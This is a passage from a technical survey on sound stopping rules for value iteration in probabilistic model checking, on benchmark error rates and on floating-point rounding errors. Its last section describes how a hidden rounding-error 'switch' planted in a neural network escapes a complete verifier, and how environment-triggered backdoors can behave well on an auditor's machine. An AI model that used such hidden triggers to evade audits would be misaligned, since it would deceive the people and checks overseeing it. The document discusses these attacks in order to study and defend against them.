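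When a model includes costs, an iteration can also make a valid upper bound worse. In an example by Baier and colleagues, under the costliest policy, moving from state A to state B costs 6, and from B the run returns to A with probability ½ and otherwise ends. The true expected costs are 12 from A and 6 from B. Starting from the valid upper bounds 14 and 10, one application of the Bellman operator gives 6 + 10 = 16 for A and 14/2 = 7 for B. The new bound for A is still valid but weaker than the old one. Baier and colleagues therefore keep the smaller of the old and new upper bounds in each state, and the larger of the old and new lower bounds.

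They also divide the model into parts in which every state can reach every other, and solve these one at a time, beginning at the goal. Each part's upper iteration uses the upper bounds of its successors, and its lower iteration uses their lower bounds, because using a single approximate number for both would break the guarantee.

### Sound value iteration: using the chance of being undecided

In interval iteration, the upper list counts every undecided run as a failure and the lower list counts none of them. *Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) replaces these extremes with better estimates obtained during the computation. For a Markov chain, the algorithm tracks x_k(s), the probability of having failed within k steps from state s, and q_k(s), the probability of still being undecided after k steps. The true risk from s is x_k(s) plus the probability of failing later, which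 is at most q_k(s) · u if u is an upper bound on the risk in every undecided state.

To find u, consider the undecided state m with the highest risk, and call that risk V. After k steps, a run from m has failed, ended safely or reached some undecided state, whose risk is at most V. So

V ≤ x_k(m) + q_k(m) · V, and therefore V ≤ x_k(m) / (1 − q_k(m))

Nobody knows in advance which state m is, so the algorithm takes the largest value of this fraction over all undecided states as u. The smallest value gives a lower bound l by the same argument. The true risk then satisfies

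x_k(s) + q_k(s) · l ≤ x*(s) ≤ x_k(s) + q_k(s) · u

The fraction is the sum of the geometric series x + qx + q²x + …, which is the risk from a state if the attempt is repeated every time the outcome remains undecided. Setting l = 0 and u = 1 gives interval iteration. On a Markov chain, Quatmann and Katoen's method never takes more steps than interval iteration with the same starting bounds.

This method can need far fewer steps than interval iteration. In the one-state system with δ = 10⁻⁶, x₁ is δ/2 and q₁ is 1 − δ, so after one step the fraction is (δ/2)/δ = ½ and both bounds equal the true risk. Interval iteration needs 13.8 million steps to approximate the same value. In Azeem, Křetínský and Weininger (2024), *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games*, a similar system with a 0.98 chance of staying undecided takes 682 steps with interval iteration and one step with this method.

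The advantage is largest when all undecided states have similar risks, because l and u are then close together even while most runs are undecided. In the coin-flip chain, the state next to the target has a risk of 0.75 and its mirror image has a risk of 0.25, so u and l always differ by at least 0.5. The method would save only about a tenth of the 10,548 steps, because most of the steps are still spent waiting for runs to end.

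When the model includes choices, the fraction alone is no longer a safe upper bound, because it describes only the policy the algorithm is currently following. Quatmann and Katoen give an example MDP with a maximal risk of 0.5. After two steps, the largest fraction under the current policy is 0.29, so using it as an upper bound would understate the risk. Their algorithm chooses actions that maximise x_k + q_k · u for the current upper bound u. It also computes a decision value, the smallest u for which those choices remain the best, and never lowers u below this value. In the example the decision value is 0.75, so the algorithm reports 0.75, which is a correct upper bound.

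The method also works for expected costs if x_k is replaced by the cost collected within k steps. In that case, the user doesn't need to supply a starting bound, because the algorithm computes one. The method still needs a model in which all end components have been merged, since a policy that can loop forever keeps q_k at 1 and makes the fraction meaningless. Azeem and colleagues later supplied a missing part of the original correctness proof.

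### Optimistic value iteration: guess, then prove

Ordinary value iteration often produces values close to the true ones but provides no proof that they are close. Hartmanns and Kaminski's optimistic value iteration therefore runs it first, stopping as usual when the last change is small, and then tests an upper bound. It raises the resulting values slightly, for example by ε, to get a candidate bound u, and applies the Bellman operator T to u. If no value rises, so that Tu ≤ u in every state, u is a valid upper bound on the true risks.

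The proof again uses monotonicity. Since the all-zero list is at most u and Tu ≤ u, applying T repeatedly gives Tⁿ0 ≤ Tⁿu ≤ u for every n. The lists Tⁿ0 are the lower bounds from ordinary value iteration, which converge to the true risks, so the true risks are also at most u. This principle is known as Park induction. The proof doesn't depend on how u was found, so u can be a heuristic guess, and a separate program could check Tu ≤ u as a certificate.

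If the check fails, the algorithm tightens the tolerance, continues value iteration from below and guesses again. Hartmanns and Kaminski show this on an example with ε = 0.05. One state reaches the target with probability 0.1, stays where it is with probability 0.8 and otherwise ends elsewhere, so the correct value is 0.5. Value iteration stops at 0.42, and the guess is 0.47. Applying the operator gives 0.8 × 0.47 + 0.1 = 0.476, which is higher than the guess, so the algorithm rejects it. With a tolerance of 0.008, value iteration next stops at about 0.474, and the guess is 0.524. The operator lowers this to 0.519, so the algorithm accepts the guess and has an interval from 0.479 to 0.519.

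On the slow one-state system, the same test detects the false result after the first step. The guess is then about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, and the operator raises it, so the algorithm keeps iterating. It needs about 13 million steps before the current value plus 10⁻⁶ can reach 0.5. Optimistic value iteration takes little computation where ordinary value iteration was already accurate, but it does not make slow models converge faster.

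It does work on some end components where interval iteration fails. In the unmerged loop of *draft* and *review*, value iteration finds 0.5 and the guess u is 0.5 + ε in both states. The operator leaves both values unchanged, so Tu ≤ u holds, which proves that u is an upper bound. Any u that satisfies this inequality is at least as large as the smallest solution of the Bellman equation, even when larger solutions exist.

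The 2019 version is not guaranteed to stop. A guess can be above the true value in every state and still fail the test. In the cost example, where the true values are 12 and 6, the operator turns the valid upper bounds 14 and 10 into 16 and 7, then 13 and 8, then 14 and 6.5. These numbers approach 12 and 6, but one of them rises in every step, so the test never succeeds. Keeping the smaller of the old and new values fixes this example, because 14 and 7 then lead to 13 and 7, neither of which has risen. Hartmanns and Kaminski report that they met such cases only in examples built for the purpose, with guesses that their own rule would not have made. When the algorithm does stop, its answer is sound. Which of the three methods is fastest depends on the model.

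### Games between an attacker and a defender

A worst-case analysis of an MDP gives every choice to an adversary. If the system also has a defender who reacts to attacks, the natural model is a stochastic game. In a turn-based game, each state belongs to one player, and the Bellman operator takes the maximum over actions in the attacker's states and the minimum in the defender's. The operator is still monotone, so lists that start at 0 and 1 still enclose the true risk. Making them meet is harder than in an MDP, because merging end components is no longer correct.

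A loop of two states illustrates this. The attacker owns state A and can either move to D or leave with a risk of 0.3. The defender owns D and can either move to A or leave with a risk of 0.1. The defender leaves immediately, so the risk from D is 0.1. The attacker therefore does better by leaving from A than by moving to D, so the risk from A is 0.3. The two states form an end component but have different risks, so merging them would give at least one the wrong value.

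Now let the defender's exit have a risk of 0.6. The defender prefers to move to A, where the attacker has to leave because circling forever would produce no failure. The risk is therefore 0.3 in both states. The upper list, however, falls from 1 to 0.6 and stays there, because D can take 0.6 from its exit or from A, and A takes 0.6 from D. So this loop needs treatment and the other did not, although the two games have the same graph. Which states belong together depends on the risks, which the algorithm is meant to compute.

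*Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Stochastic Games with Quantitative Objectives* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Weininger, 2023) handles this circularity by grouping states temporarily, according to the current bounds, and revising the groups as the bounds improve. For failure probabilities, the algorithm lowers the upper values in a group to the value of the attacker's best exit, which is called deflating. In the example, it lowers both values from 0.6 to 0.3. For long-run averages and total rewards, staying in the loop can also have value, so the algorithm must compare the values of staying and leaving. The paper gives the first sound stopping rules for games with these two objectives. It also gives a version that reduces a game to a sequence of MDPs, so any faster MDP method can speed up solving games.

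The alternatives to interval iteration also extend to games, but with more effort. *Optimistic and Topological Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (Azeem, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2022) adapts the guess-and-verify method to games with end components. For sound value iteration, Azeem, Křetínský and Weininger found that deflating does not work directly, because the method derives its upper bound from x_k, q_k and u rather than storing an upper value for each state that could be lowered. They had to split end components into smaller pieces than interval iteration requires, and they had to prove that the lower bound converges, which is automatic in the other methods.

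Concurrent games, in which both players choose at the same moment, are harder still. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* extends two-sided value iteration to them, which gives a bound on the error at each step. Another difficulty is that the risks in two states may differ by an amount too small to write down in reasonable space. *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) avoids this problem for MDPs that arise in the analysis of such games. It constructs lists of upper and lower bounds that satisfy the required Bellman inequalities exactly, lie within ε of the true values, and take only polynomial space.

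## Benchmark measurements of wrong results and of the cost of guarantees

Haddad and Monmege designed their chain to make the last-change check fail, so it does not show how common such failures are on ordinary models. Several groups have since measured how often the check fails on models built for other purposes, and how much extra time the sound methods take.

### How often the check missed its tolerance

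Baier and colleagues ran PRISM on 294 model-property pairs from its benchmark suite, with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. They compared each result with the exact value where available, and otherwise with the result of interval iteration. Where they had both, interval iteration had the expected precision.

With the absolute check, 67 of the 294 results (23 per cent) were off by more than the tolerance. Two were off by more than 10⁻³, and none by more than 10⁻².

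The two largest errors are both in the expected number of steps in a model of a consensus protocol. The exact maximum is 3,267 steps. PRISM returned 3,266.9987 with the absolute check and 3,262.69 with the relative check. Each error is about 1,300 times the tolerance for its check, but the larger one is only 0.13 per cent of the exact value.

Since the two large errors were in step counts, every probability computed with the absolute check was within 10⁻³ of its reference value. This accuracy is good enough for most purposes if the probability is near one half. For a claim that a risk is below 1 in 1,000, an error of almost 10⁻³ would be nearly as large as the limit.

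The same group found a much larger error outside the suite, in an error-handler model they had built for separate work and had not designed to cause numerical errors. The model was inspired by a published design for hardware-assisted fault tolerance. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, value iteration gave a probability of 0.3286, while interval iteration gave 0.6871. If this were a probability of failure and the limit were 0.5, the first result would lead to approval and the second to rejection.

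### The case for the last-change check

People who use the last-change check can accept all the counterexamples and still have reasons to prefer it. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021), a survey, explains that tools mostly use value iteration because it is fast and can handle large models. Hartmanns and Kaminski explain that tools report its results as final because, on most case studies so far, it converges fast enough for the true error to meet the tolerance. The PRISM suite results support this view, since an engineer who needed two correct digits of a probability near one half would have got them every time. The data behind a model seldom justify more digits than that, so on this view a second iteration from above uses computing time for precision that nobody needs.

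The argument is sound for users who know their model is an easy one. But the tool prints the same kind of number for the consensus protocol, where the error is harmless, and for the error handler, where the result is less than half the true value.

Tightening the tolerance and checking whether the answer changes sometimes reveals a wrong result. Quatmann and Katoen describe a small MDP with a maximal probability of 0.75, for which both PRISM and Storm returned 0.7248 at a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. At 10⁻⁸ the result was 0.7497, so a user who tried both settings would have noticed a problem. On the one-state system with δ = 10⁻⁷, however, tolerances of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁷ both stop the iteration after its first step, so they give the same answer, which is far too low.

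The organisers of QComp, a friendly competition between tools of this kind, ran into the same difficulty. *On Correctness, Precision, and Performance in Quantitative Verification*, by Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, reports on the 2020 edition and looks back at the 2019 rules, which required a relative error of at most 10⁻³. Because the correct answers were known in advance, each team could have picked the loosest tolerance that still gave an acceptable result for each problem. This would have made value iteration look both correct and very fast, but ordinary users could not do the same without already knowing the answer. The teams agreed to use a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ throughout, PRISM's default. This was fair among the tools that used value iteration, but it disadvantaged tools that had only slower, guaranteed methods, which Budde and colleagues write were in effect penalised for being correct.

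### Why the error rate does not carry over to new models

The PRISM figures cannot be read as a failure rate, because the 294 problems are neither a random sample nor independent. Several share a model, including the two with the largest errors. If the problems had been drawn independently and at random from all the models that engineers will ever check, finding no error above 10⁻² would put the share of such errors below about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

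The error counts in the revised practitioner's guide depend on which 80 problems Hartmanns and colleagues chose. They started from a larger collection and kept the problems on which at least one algorithm took more than 5 seconds and at least one finished within 120 seconds. From the remaining 144, they chose 80 by hand to get a varied set that included cases where some algorithms give wrong answers. On this set, value iteration with the last-change check gave 5 wrong answers in Storm and 7 in another model checker, mcsta. They counted an answer as wrong only if its relative error was above 10⁻³, a thousand times the tolerance they had set. They had reference values for 71 of the 80 problems, so further errors could have gone unnoticed.

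Neither these rates of 6 and 9 per cent nor the zero rate of large errors in the PRISM suite is a general failure rate. The guide's set includes difficult cases that its authors looked for, while the older suite contains many models that are easy for value iteration.

Safety models may well be harder than average, because each step of a reliable, long-running system has only a small chance of settling the outcome. The tests by Hartmanns and Kaminski fit this pattern. Apart from Haddad and Monmege's chain, the problems that were difficult for value iteration included models of an embedded control system and a fault-tolerant workstation cluster, which engineers build to study reliability.

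Most of these measurements also concern Markov chains and MDPs with simple properties. Tools for richer models, such as stochastic games and MDPs in which the agent sees only part of the state, are much less mature, and far less is known about how often their results are wrong.

### What a guarantee costs

Interval iteration updates two lists instead of one, so each step takes about twice the work, and it may also need more steps. Baier and colleagues measured both effects on the problems in the PRISM suite that ask for an expected cost, where finding a starting upper bound is hardest. The number of steps rose at most about sixfold, except on one problem, where it rose from 5 to 159. The largest relative increases in running time were on problems that value iteration had solved in under a second. On the other problems, the increases were mostly modest. On problems that ask for a probability,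 the number of steps rose even less.

The number of steps depended only weakly on the quality of the starting bound. One way of computing the bound gave values several orders of magnitude closer to the truth than another, but the number of steps differed by a much smaller factor. If each step removes a fixed share of the excess, an upper list that starts a thousand times too high needs only a fixed number of extra steps. However, the simple method based on the smallest transition probability gave bounds too large for the computer's ordinary number format on about half of the problems.

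Splitting a model into parts and solving them in order can offset much of the extra computation that guarantees require. When Baier and colleagues did this, the number of multiplications often fell by a factor of ten or more for both value iteration and interval iteration.

Later methods reduced the overhead further. Quatmann and Katoen tested sound value iteration on 130 problems in Storm and found it about 20 per cent faster than interval iteration on average. Its advantage was largest on problems that needed many steps. When they also split the models into parts, it was competitive in speed with value iteration that gives no guarantee.

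Hartmanns and Kaminski tested optimistic value iteration on 94 problems, half about probabilities and half about expected costs. In most cases it took less than 50 per cent longer than value iteration, and seldom more than twice as long. All three sound methods gave correct results wherever a reference value was available, but value iteration sometimes did not. On many of the problems where the guarantee took much more time, value iteration gave a wrong result. The last-change check therefore saves time partly by stopping before the computation reaches the right answer.

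In one track of the 2020 competition, tools had to use a method that guarantees a relative error of at most 10⁻⁶. In another, they could use methods without a guarantee, and an error of 10⁻³ was acceptable. Each tool had 30 minutes per problem, and a wrong answer did not count as a solution. The table shows how many problems each tool solved with its default settings, counting only problems that all the general-purpose tools in the track supported.

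| Tool | Guaranteed to 10⁻⁶, of 43 problems | No guarantee needed, of 41 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Storm, choosing its own settings | 42 | 41 |
| PRISM | 36 | 38 |
| mcsta | 33 | 30 |

The two sets of problems differ slightly, so small differences in the results mean little. But the guarantee did not make any of these tools fail on a large number of problems.

More recent results are similar. On the 80 problems in the revised guide, value iteration with the last-change check was the fastest method, but in Storm, interval iteration and optimistic value iteration each gave 77 correct answers and no wrong ones, compared with 74 correct answers for value iteration. Hartmanns and colleagues found no clear winner among the sound methods. Using a different tool's version of the same method could matter as much as changing methods. They suspect that earlier studies favoured the newer methods partly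 because of inefficient versions of interval iteration or the choice of problems.

The revised guide deliberately includes models with larger end components, and on several of these, optimistic value iteration did not finish unless the tool merged the end components first. Merging takes time, which is wasted on models with nothing to merge.

A proof about a method does not cover mistakes in the program that implements it. On the same 80 problems, mcsta gave 2 wrong answers with optimistic value iteration, 12 with interval iteration and 13 with sound value iteration. Hartmanns and colleagues believe that bugs in mcsta's code for merging end components are at least partly responsible. A user who switched from the last-change check to either of the two older sound methods for safety would have got more wrong answers from mcsta on these problems. In the competition's guaranteed track, a version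 of Storm with fixed settings also gave one wrong answer.

### Wrong answers from policy iteration and linear programming

In theory, policy iteration and linear programming both give exact answers and need no stopping rule of this kind, but most programs for them use rounded arithmetic and their own tolerances. Hartmanns and colleagues compared both methods with value iteration on the same 80 problems. The linear-programming solvers in this table include four commercial ones: Gurobi, COPT, Mosek and CPLEX.

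| Method | Tool | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration, last-change check | Storm | 74 | 5 | 1 |
| Value iteration, last-change check | mcsta | 72 | 7 | 1 |
| Interval iteration | Storm | 77 | 0 | 3 |
| Optimistic value iteration | Storm | 77 | 0 | 3 |
| Gurobi | Storm | 47 | 1 | 32 |
| COPT | mcsta | 44 | 1 | 35 |
| HiGHS | mcsta | 38 | 1 | 41 |
| Mosek | mcsta | 32 | 0 | 48 |
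| CPLEX | mcsta | 28 | 1 | 51 |
| Glop | mcsta | 19 | 0 | 61 |

The solvers made few errors, but they also left many problems unsolved, so they had fewer chances to be wrong. *A Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, 2023) had found more wrong answers from such solvers on a different set of problems.

A linear-programming solver can go wrong for much the same reason as the last-change check. In a model that converges slowly, numbers that almost satisfy the Bellman equation can be far from the true risks. The solver accepts a solution that violates the inequalities by up to a small tolerance, which is 10⁻⁶ by default in Gurobi. For the one-state system with δ = 10⁻⁶, the correct answer is 0.5, the smallest x that satisfies x ≥ (1 − δ)x + δ/2. But x = 0 violates the inequality by only 5 × 10⁻⁷, so a solver could accept it.

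To test this, Hartmanns and colleagues built a family of MDPs by adding an action to Haddad and Monmege's line of states. The action jumps straight to one of the two ends, with equal probability. The maximal probability of reaching the target end is 2/3 and the minimal one is 1/3. On short lines, every solver computed both values correctly. With 18 states on each side of the middle, Gurobi, COPT and CPLEX were still correct to within 0.01. On longer lines they gave about 1/2 for both, as if jumping were always the best choice. Policy iteration in Storm gave the same wrong values once there were more than 20 states on each side, and even SoPlex, the most robust of the solvers, failed beyond 34. Only Storm's exact arithmetic remained correct, but it took longer to run.

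When their tolerance was tightened from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁹, Gurobi and HiGHS could handle lines with up to 28 states on each side, instead of 12. Gurobi accepts no tolerance below 10⁻⁹. As with value iteration, each setting works only up to a certain model size.

Hartmanns and colleagues use a small example to prove that policy iteration has a further weakness. An agent can choose action *a*, which leads to failure with probability 0.1 and otherwise to a safe end, or action *b*, which usually returns it to the start but ends the run with a small probability δ. Half of the runs that end through *b* end in failure, so an agent that always chooses *b* fails with probability 0.5, the maximum risk.

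Suppose policy iteration starts with the policy that chooses *a*, δ is 10⁻⁶, and each policy evaluation may be wrong by up to 10⁻⁶. The evaluation may then report a risk of 0.100001 for *a*. Trying *b* once and then returning to *a* has a risk of 0.1000004, which looks slightly lower, so the algorithm keeps *a* and stops. It reports a maximal risk of about 0.1 instead of 0.5, even though each evaluation was within its error bound. The algorithm can compare actions soundly by computing an interval for each and switching or stopping only when one action's lower bound is above the upper bounds of all the others.

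Hartmanns and colleagues conclude that value iteration, including its optimistic variant, is a sensible default, and that other algorithms are better in particular settings.

### What the tools do unless told otherwise

PRISM and Storm both used value iteration by default when Quatmann and Katoen described them in 2018. A year later, Hartmanns and Kaminski wrote that several tools still defaulted to the unsound check because the sound alternatives took effort to program. They argued that there was no longer any excuse for this, because optimistic value iteration is easy to add to an existing tool.

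By 2020 the main tools had sound methods available. For the competition's guaranteed track, PRISM used interval iteration on Markov chains and MDPs, while Storm and mcsta used optimistic value iteration for reachability probabilities and expected costs. For the track without guarantees, all three used plain value iteration on MDPs. The organisers let each team submit the settings it would now recommend, even if these differed from the tool's defaults. Budde and colleagues explain that tool authors may keep an old default they would no longer choose, because changing it could disrupt existing users. The revised guide of 2026 still describes variants of value iteration as the default in all the competing model checkers.

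The tool's name and a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ are therefore not enough to interpret a reported risk, because they could describe either a guaranteed interval or a result from the last-change check. A safety report should also name the tool's version, the method and the type of stopping rule, and quote the upper bound if the method produced one.

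## Rounding errors in probability tools and neural-network verifiers

An upper bound from interval iteration can be too low, because its proof assumes exact arithmetic but the tools compute with floating-point numbers. Most neural-network verifiers have a similar weakness, because they assume exact arithmetic, which the deployed network does not use.

### How 64-bit arithmetic rounds

The standard 64-bit format has one bit for the sign, 11 for an exponent and 52 for the digits, which gives about 16 significant decimal digits. The gap between neighbouring numbers therefore depends on their size. Near 10⁻¹⁸ the gap is about 2 × 10⁻³⁴, while between ½ and 1 it is 2⁻⁵³, or about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶. After each operation, the processor normally rounds the exact result to the nearest number in the format. If two are equally near, it picks the one whose last binary digit is 0.

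The format can therefore hold 10⁻¹⁸ very accurately, but not ½ + 10⁻¹⁸. The next number it can hold above ½ is about ½ + 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶, so the sum rounds to ½.

### A risk of ½ + 10⁻¹⁸ against a limit of ½

*Probabilistic Model Checking and Reliability of Results* (Wimmer, Kortus and colleagues, 2008) illustrates this gap with a six-state Markov chain. If reaching the target state counts as failure, a run fails directly with probability ½. With probability 10⁻⁶ it enters a side branch, where it fails only if two further events occur, each with probability 10⁻⁶. In all other cases the run ends safely. The total probability of failure is ½ + 10⁻¹⁸, so the claim that it is at most ½ is false.

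They put this claim inside a larger question whose answer is a probability of 1 if the claim holds and 0 if it does not. PRISM 3.1.1 and MRMC 1.2.2 both returned 1.

Hartmanns (2021), in *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic*, used newer tools to repeat the test on a simplified chain with the same risk, and had them check directly whether the risk is at most ½.

| Tool | Method | Answer |
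|---|---|---|
| PRISM 4.7 | Default | Yes (wrong) |
| PRISM 4.7 | Interval iteration, ε of 10⁻¹¹ or more | No (correct) |
| PRISM 4.7 | Interval iteration, ε of 10⁻¹² or less | Yes (wrong) |
| PRISM 4.7 | Exact fractions | No (correct) |
| Storm 1.6.4 | Default | Yes (wrong) |
| Storm 1.6.4 | "Sound" option | Yes (wrong) |
| Storm 1.6.4 | Exact fractions | No (correct) |
| mcsta 3.1 | Interval, sound or optimistic value iteration | Yes (wrong) |
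| mcsta 3.1 | Linear programming with Glop | Yes (wrong) |

With interval iteration, mcsta also reported the interval [0.5, 0.5], which does not contain the true risk.

A calculation by hand suggests why PRISM gave the wrong answer only at the tighter tolerances. The upper bound starts at 1 and falls to ½ + 10⁻⁶, then ½ + 10⁻¹², then ½ + 10⁻¹⁸, which the processor rounds to ½. The lower bound is already ½. With a tolerance of 10⁻¹¹ or more, the iteration stops at ½ + 10⁻¹² or earlier, and the midpoint of the interval is still above ½. With a tolerance of 10⁻¹², it takes one more step and both bounds become ½. If this is what happened, PRISM gave the right answer at the looser tolerances only because its upper bound was still too high.

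When the limit lies inside the computed interval, the tool should report "unknown" or continue with a smaller tolerance. Hartmanns found that none of the three tools appeared to check whether the limit was inside the interval.

### When such a small error matters

On its own, an error of 10⁻¹⁸ doesn't matter in practice. Nobody knows a component's failure rate to 18 digits, and an engineer who leaves a margin of even one part in a million below the limit would never notice the error. Wimmer and colleagues argue that uncertain inputs don't excuse careless computation once people have agreed on the best available values. That is a good reason to treat input error and rounding error separately, but a rounding error this small becomes serious only if a later step in the calculation enlarges it.

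A yes-or-no answer can turn a tiny numerical difference into a large one. In the 2008 test, a difference of 10⁻¹⁸ in one step changed the final probability from 0 to 1. The risk is greatest in automated analyses that base one yes-or-no answer on another without showing anyone the number behind it.

Wimmer, Kortus and colleagues warn in *The Demand for Reliability in Probabilistic Verification* that rounding can also change a model's structure, by turning a very small transition probability into 0 and so removing the transition. They also found that, for large models, PRISM used a software library with a default tolerance much coarser than the precision of the 64-bit format. The library treated two values as equal if they differed by at most 10⁻¹². Such a library can merge a probability of 10⁻¹³ with 0, which makes a failure state that depends on that transition look unreachable.

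Small errors can also add up. Hartmanns describes a Patriot missile battery in Saudi Arabia whose software converted clock ticks to seconds using a rounded value of 1/10. After 100 hours of continuous operation, the error was large enough to misplace an incoming missile by more than half a kilometre. The battery failed to intercept it, and 28 people died.

Some systems inherently amplify small differences. A random walk that starts in the middle of a line and moves left or right with equal probability has probability ½ of reaching the right-hand end before the left. If each end is a million steps away, increasing the probability of moving right to ½ + 10⁻⁶ raises the probability of reaching the right-hand end first to 0.98. An error the size of 64-bit rounding would have the same effect only on a line of more than 10¹⁶ steps, far more than any tool can store. With 32-bit numbers, tens of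 millions of steps would be enough.

Safety claims usually concern small probabilities, and floating-point numbers are very precise near 0. A tool loses this precision if it computes the probability of staying safe and subtracts it from 1. A risk of 10⁻¹⁷ then becomes exactly 0, because 1 − 10⁻¹⁷ rounds to 1.

Wimmer and colleagues suggest that tools warn users by reporting how close a computed probability is to the limit, which takes little computation. In their example the distance is 0, so the user would know not to trust the verdict. However, this distance does not bound the error.

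### Rounding each bound in its safe direction

The IEEE 754 standard for floating-point arithmetic lets a program choose the rounding direction. Hartmanns uses this in interval iteration by rounding every operation on the lower list down and every operation on the upper list up, including the divisions that produce the transition probabilities. If the model contains the fraction 1/10, the lower list uses a number slightly below it and the upper list a number slightly above it.

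This keeps the bounds valid because each exact step preserves them, and rounding can only lower a lower bound or raise an upper one. The program also rounds up the distance between the lists before comparing it with the tolerance, so it does not stop too early.

On the chain with risk ½ + 10⁻¹⁸, every version with directed rounding returned "unknown". No interval with 64-bit floating-point endpoints could have given a definite answer, because the narrowest one that contains the true risk runs from ½ to about ½ + 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶.

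The drawback is that the bounds may never come within the tolerance of each other. Once the exact improvement in a step is smaller than the gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers, rounding can cancel it, and the bounds stop changing. In the one-state system that leaves *running* with probability 10⁻⁶ per step, the interval between the bounds narrows to less than a billionth in 64-bit arithmetic before this happens, but in 32-bit arithmetic it would stop shrinking while still more than 0.1 wide.

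Values can also stall under ordinary rounding. In one part of the 2020 competition, mcsta ran value iteration until the values stopped changing. In 9 of the 44 problems it attempted this way, the final values were off by more than the required tolerance. Hartmanns expects values to stall more often under directed rounding, so his program stops when a full pass changes nothing and returns its current interval, which is valid but wider than requested.

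He measured the slowdown from directed rounding on 31 benchmark problems and four computers. Most processors need extra instructions to change the rounding direction, and the usual form of interval iteration changes it twice for every state in every step. On an Intel laptop, these changes roughly doubled the running time when made with hand-written machine instructions, and the standard C function was far slower. Updating the whole lower list before the upper one requires only two changes per step. With that order, directed rounding added almost no running time, but the order itself was up to twice as slow as the usual one. Processors with the AVX-512 instruction set can specify the direction inside each instruction, and on the one such machine tested, the slowdown nearly vanished.

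The harder obstacle is programming. Java, C# and Python give no control over the rounding direction. In C, the GCC compiler may reuse a result computed before the direction changed, so Hartmanns inspected the compiled code by hand. Directed rounding also makes it possible to prove an implementation correct, which nobody can do while its rounding makes it incorrect. A machine-checked implementation with directed rounding now exists.

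### Why a proof about a neural network can fail when the network runs

A neural network repeatedly forms weighted sums of numbers and applies a simple function to each sum. A classifier, such as one that recognises handwritten digits, produces a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. Neural-network verifiers are programs that try to prove that a network has some property for every input in a region. The most common property is robustness, which means that the network picks the same class for every input within a distance ε of a given one. Researchers have also applied verifiers to networks for aircraft collision avoidance.

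When a property has been proved in this way, a risk calculation may assign probability 0 to its failure. That value is unjustified if the proof does not cover the network that actually runs.

Most verifiers analyze a network as if it computed with exact real numbers. The deployed network rounds, so its results depend on the order of operations. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with the sum 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, evaluating it from left to right gives 0, because 2020 is too small to change 10²⁰. Subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ before adding 2020 gives the correct answer, 2020.

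A network adds up hundreds of terms at a time, often in an order its designer did not choose. *TAO* (2025), a protocol for checking neural-network computations, attributes differences between runs to the order of additions, software that fuses several operations into one, and hardware scheduling. The same network file can therefore give slightly different scores on two machines.

Rounding can make a simple function lose a property that it has over the real numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of x / (|x| + 1), which over the real numbers never decreases as x increases. In 32-bit arithmetic, raising x from 15 to about 15.000003 lowers the result from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994.

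### False guarantees for image classifiers

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for false guarantees from MIPVerify, a complete verifier. Complete verifiers are designed to decide every case exactly, so they leave no margin to absorb rounding errors. Jia and Rinard used networks they had trained to be robust, which classified handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10).

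They took 32 images from each dataset that MIPVerify had declared robust and adjusted the brightness until each image only just passed verification. They then searched for a nearby image that the network, when run, put in a different class. They tested five ways of computing the same network in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, for a total of 320 cases. The search succeeded in 82, 16 for the digits and 66 for the photographs. A fast method with larger rounding errors was the most vulnerable, failing in 7 of 32 cases for the digits and 25 of 32 for the photographs.

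Jia and Rinard deliberately adjusted the images' brightness to put them at the edge of what the verifier would accept, so 82 in 320 does not estimate how often ordinary guarantees fail. Incomplete verifiers, which overestimate how much the scores can change and sometimes reach no verdict, were harder to mislead. One of them, CROWN, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digit images but for none of the adjusted ones. Jia and Rinard could still make CROWN give false guarantees when they designed the network themselves.

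Zombori and colleagues showed how large the discrepancy can become if the supplier of a network is dishonest. They added a hidden switch, controlled by a rounding error, to a digit classifier. A slight change to one corner of any image then made the running network give a different answer. MIPVerify did not detect the switch and reported that 4.38 per cent of the test images were vulnerable, the same as for the original network, when the correct figure was 100 per cent.

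Zombori and colleagues' defence is to change every weight at random by a tiny proportion before verification. Changes of up to one part in a billion left the accuracy at 98.11 per cent. In about half of the altered networks, the switch stopped working. When they verified a network in which the switch still worked, MIPVerify detected the problem for 98.3 per cent of the test images. The defence targets this particular construction, and they expect other numerical attacks to be possible.

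Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, describes attacks triggered by the environment in which the network runs, such as its precision or order of summation, rather than by the input. A network with such a trigger could behave well on an auditor's machine but badly on a customer's.

Murray ran his own experiments to test whether rounding also matters when suppliers are honest. He studied an incomplete method that first computes a Lipschitz constant, which is an upper bound on how fast the scores can change as the input changes. If a competing score can gain at most L on the winning score per unit of distance, an image is robust up to distance ε whenever the winning score leads by more than L × ε. This test is conservative because L is usually an overestimate. Murray tested a program by Tobler and colleagues that also computed with exact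 fractions and came with a formal proof of correctness.

It still gave false guarantees for the networks as they ran in 32-bit arithmetic. Murray collected 30 false guarantees for each of three image classifiers, all at distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. People normally use distances between 0.141 and 0.3 for these networks, which are at least 70,000 times larger. He searched around every certified test image at those larger distances and found no false guarantees. The search could have missed some, but the results suggest that rounding is a minor problem for ordinary networks of this kind.

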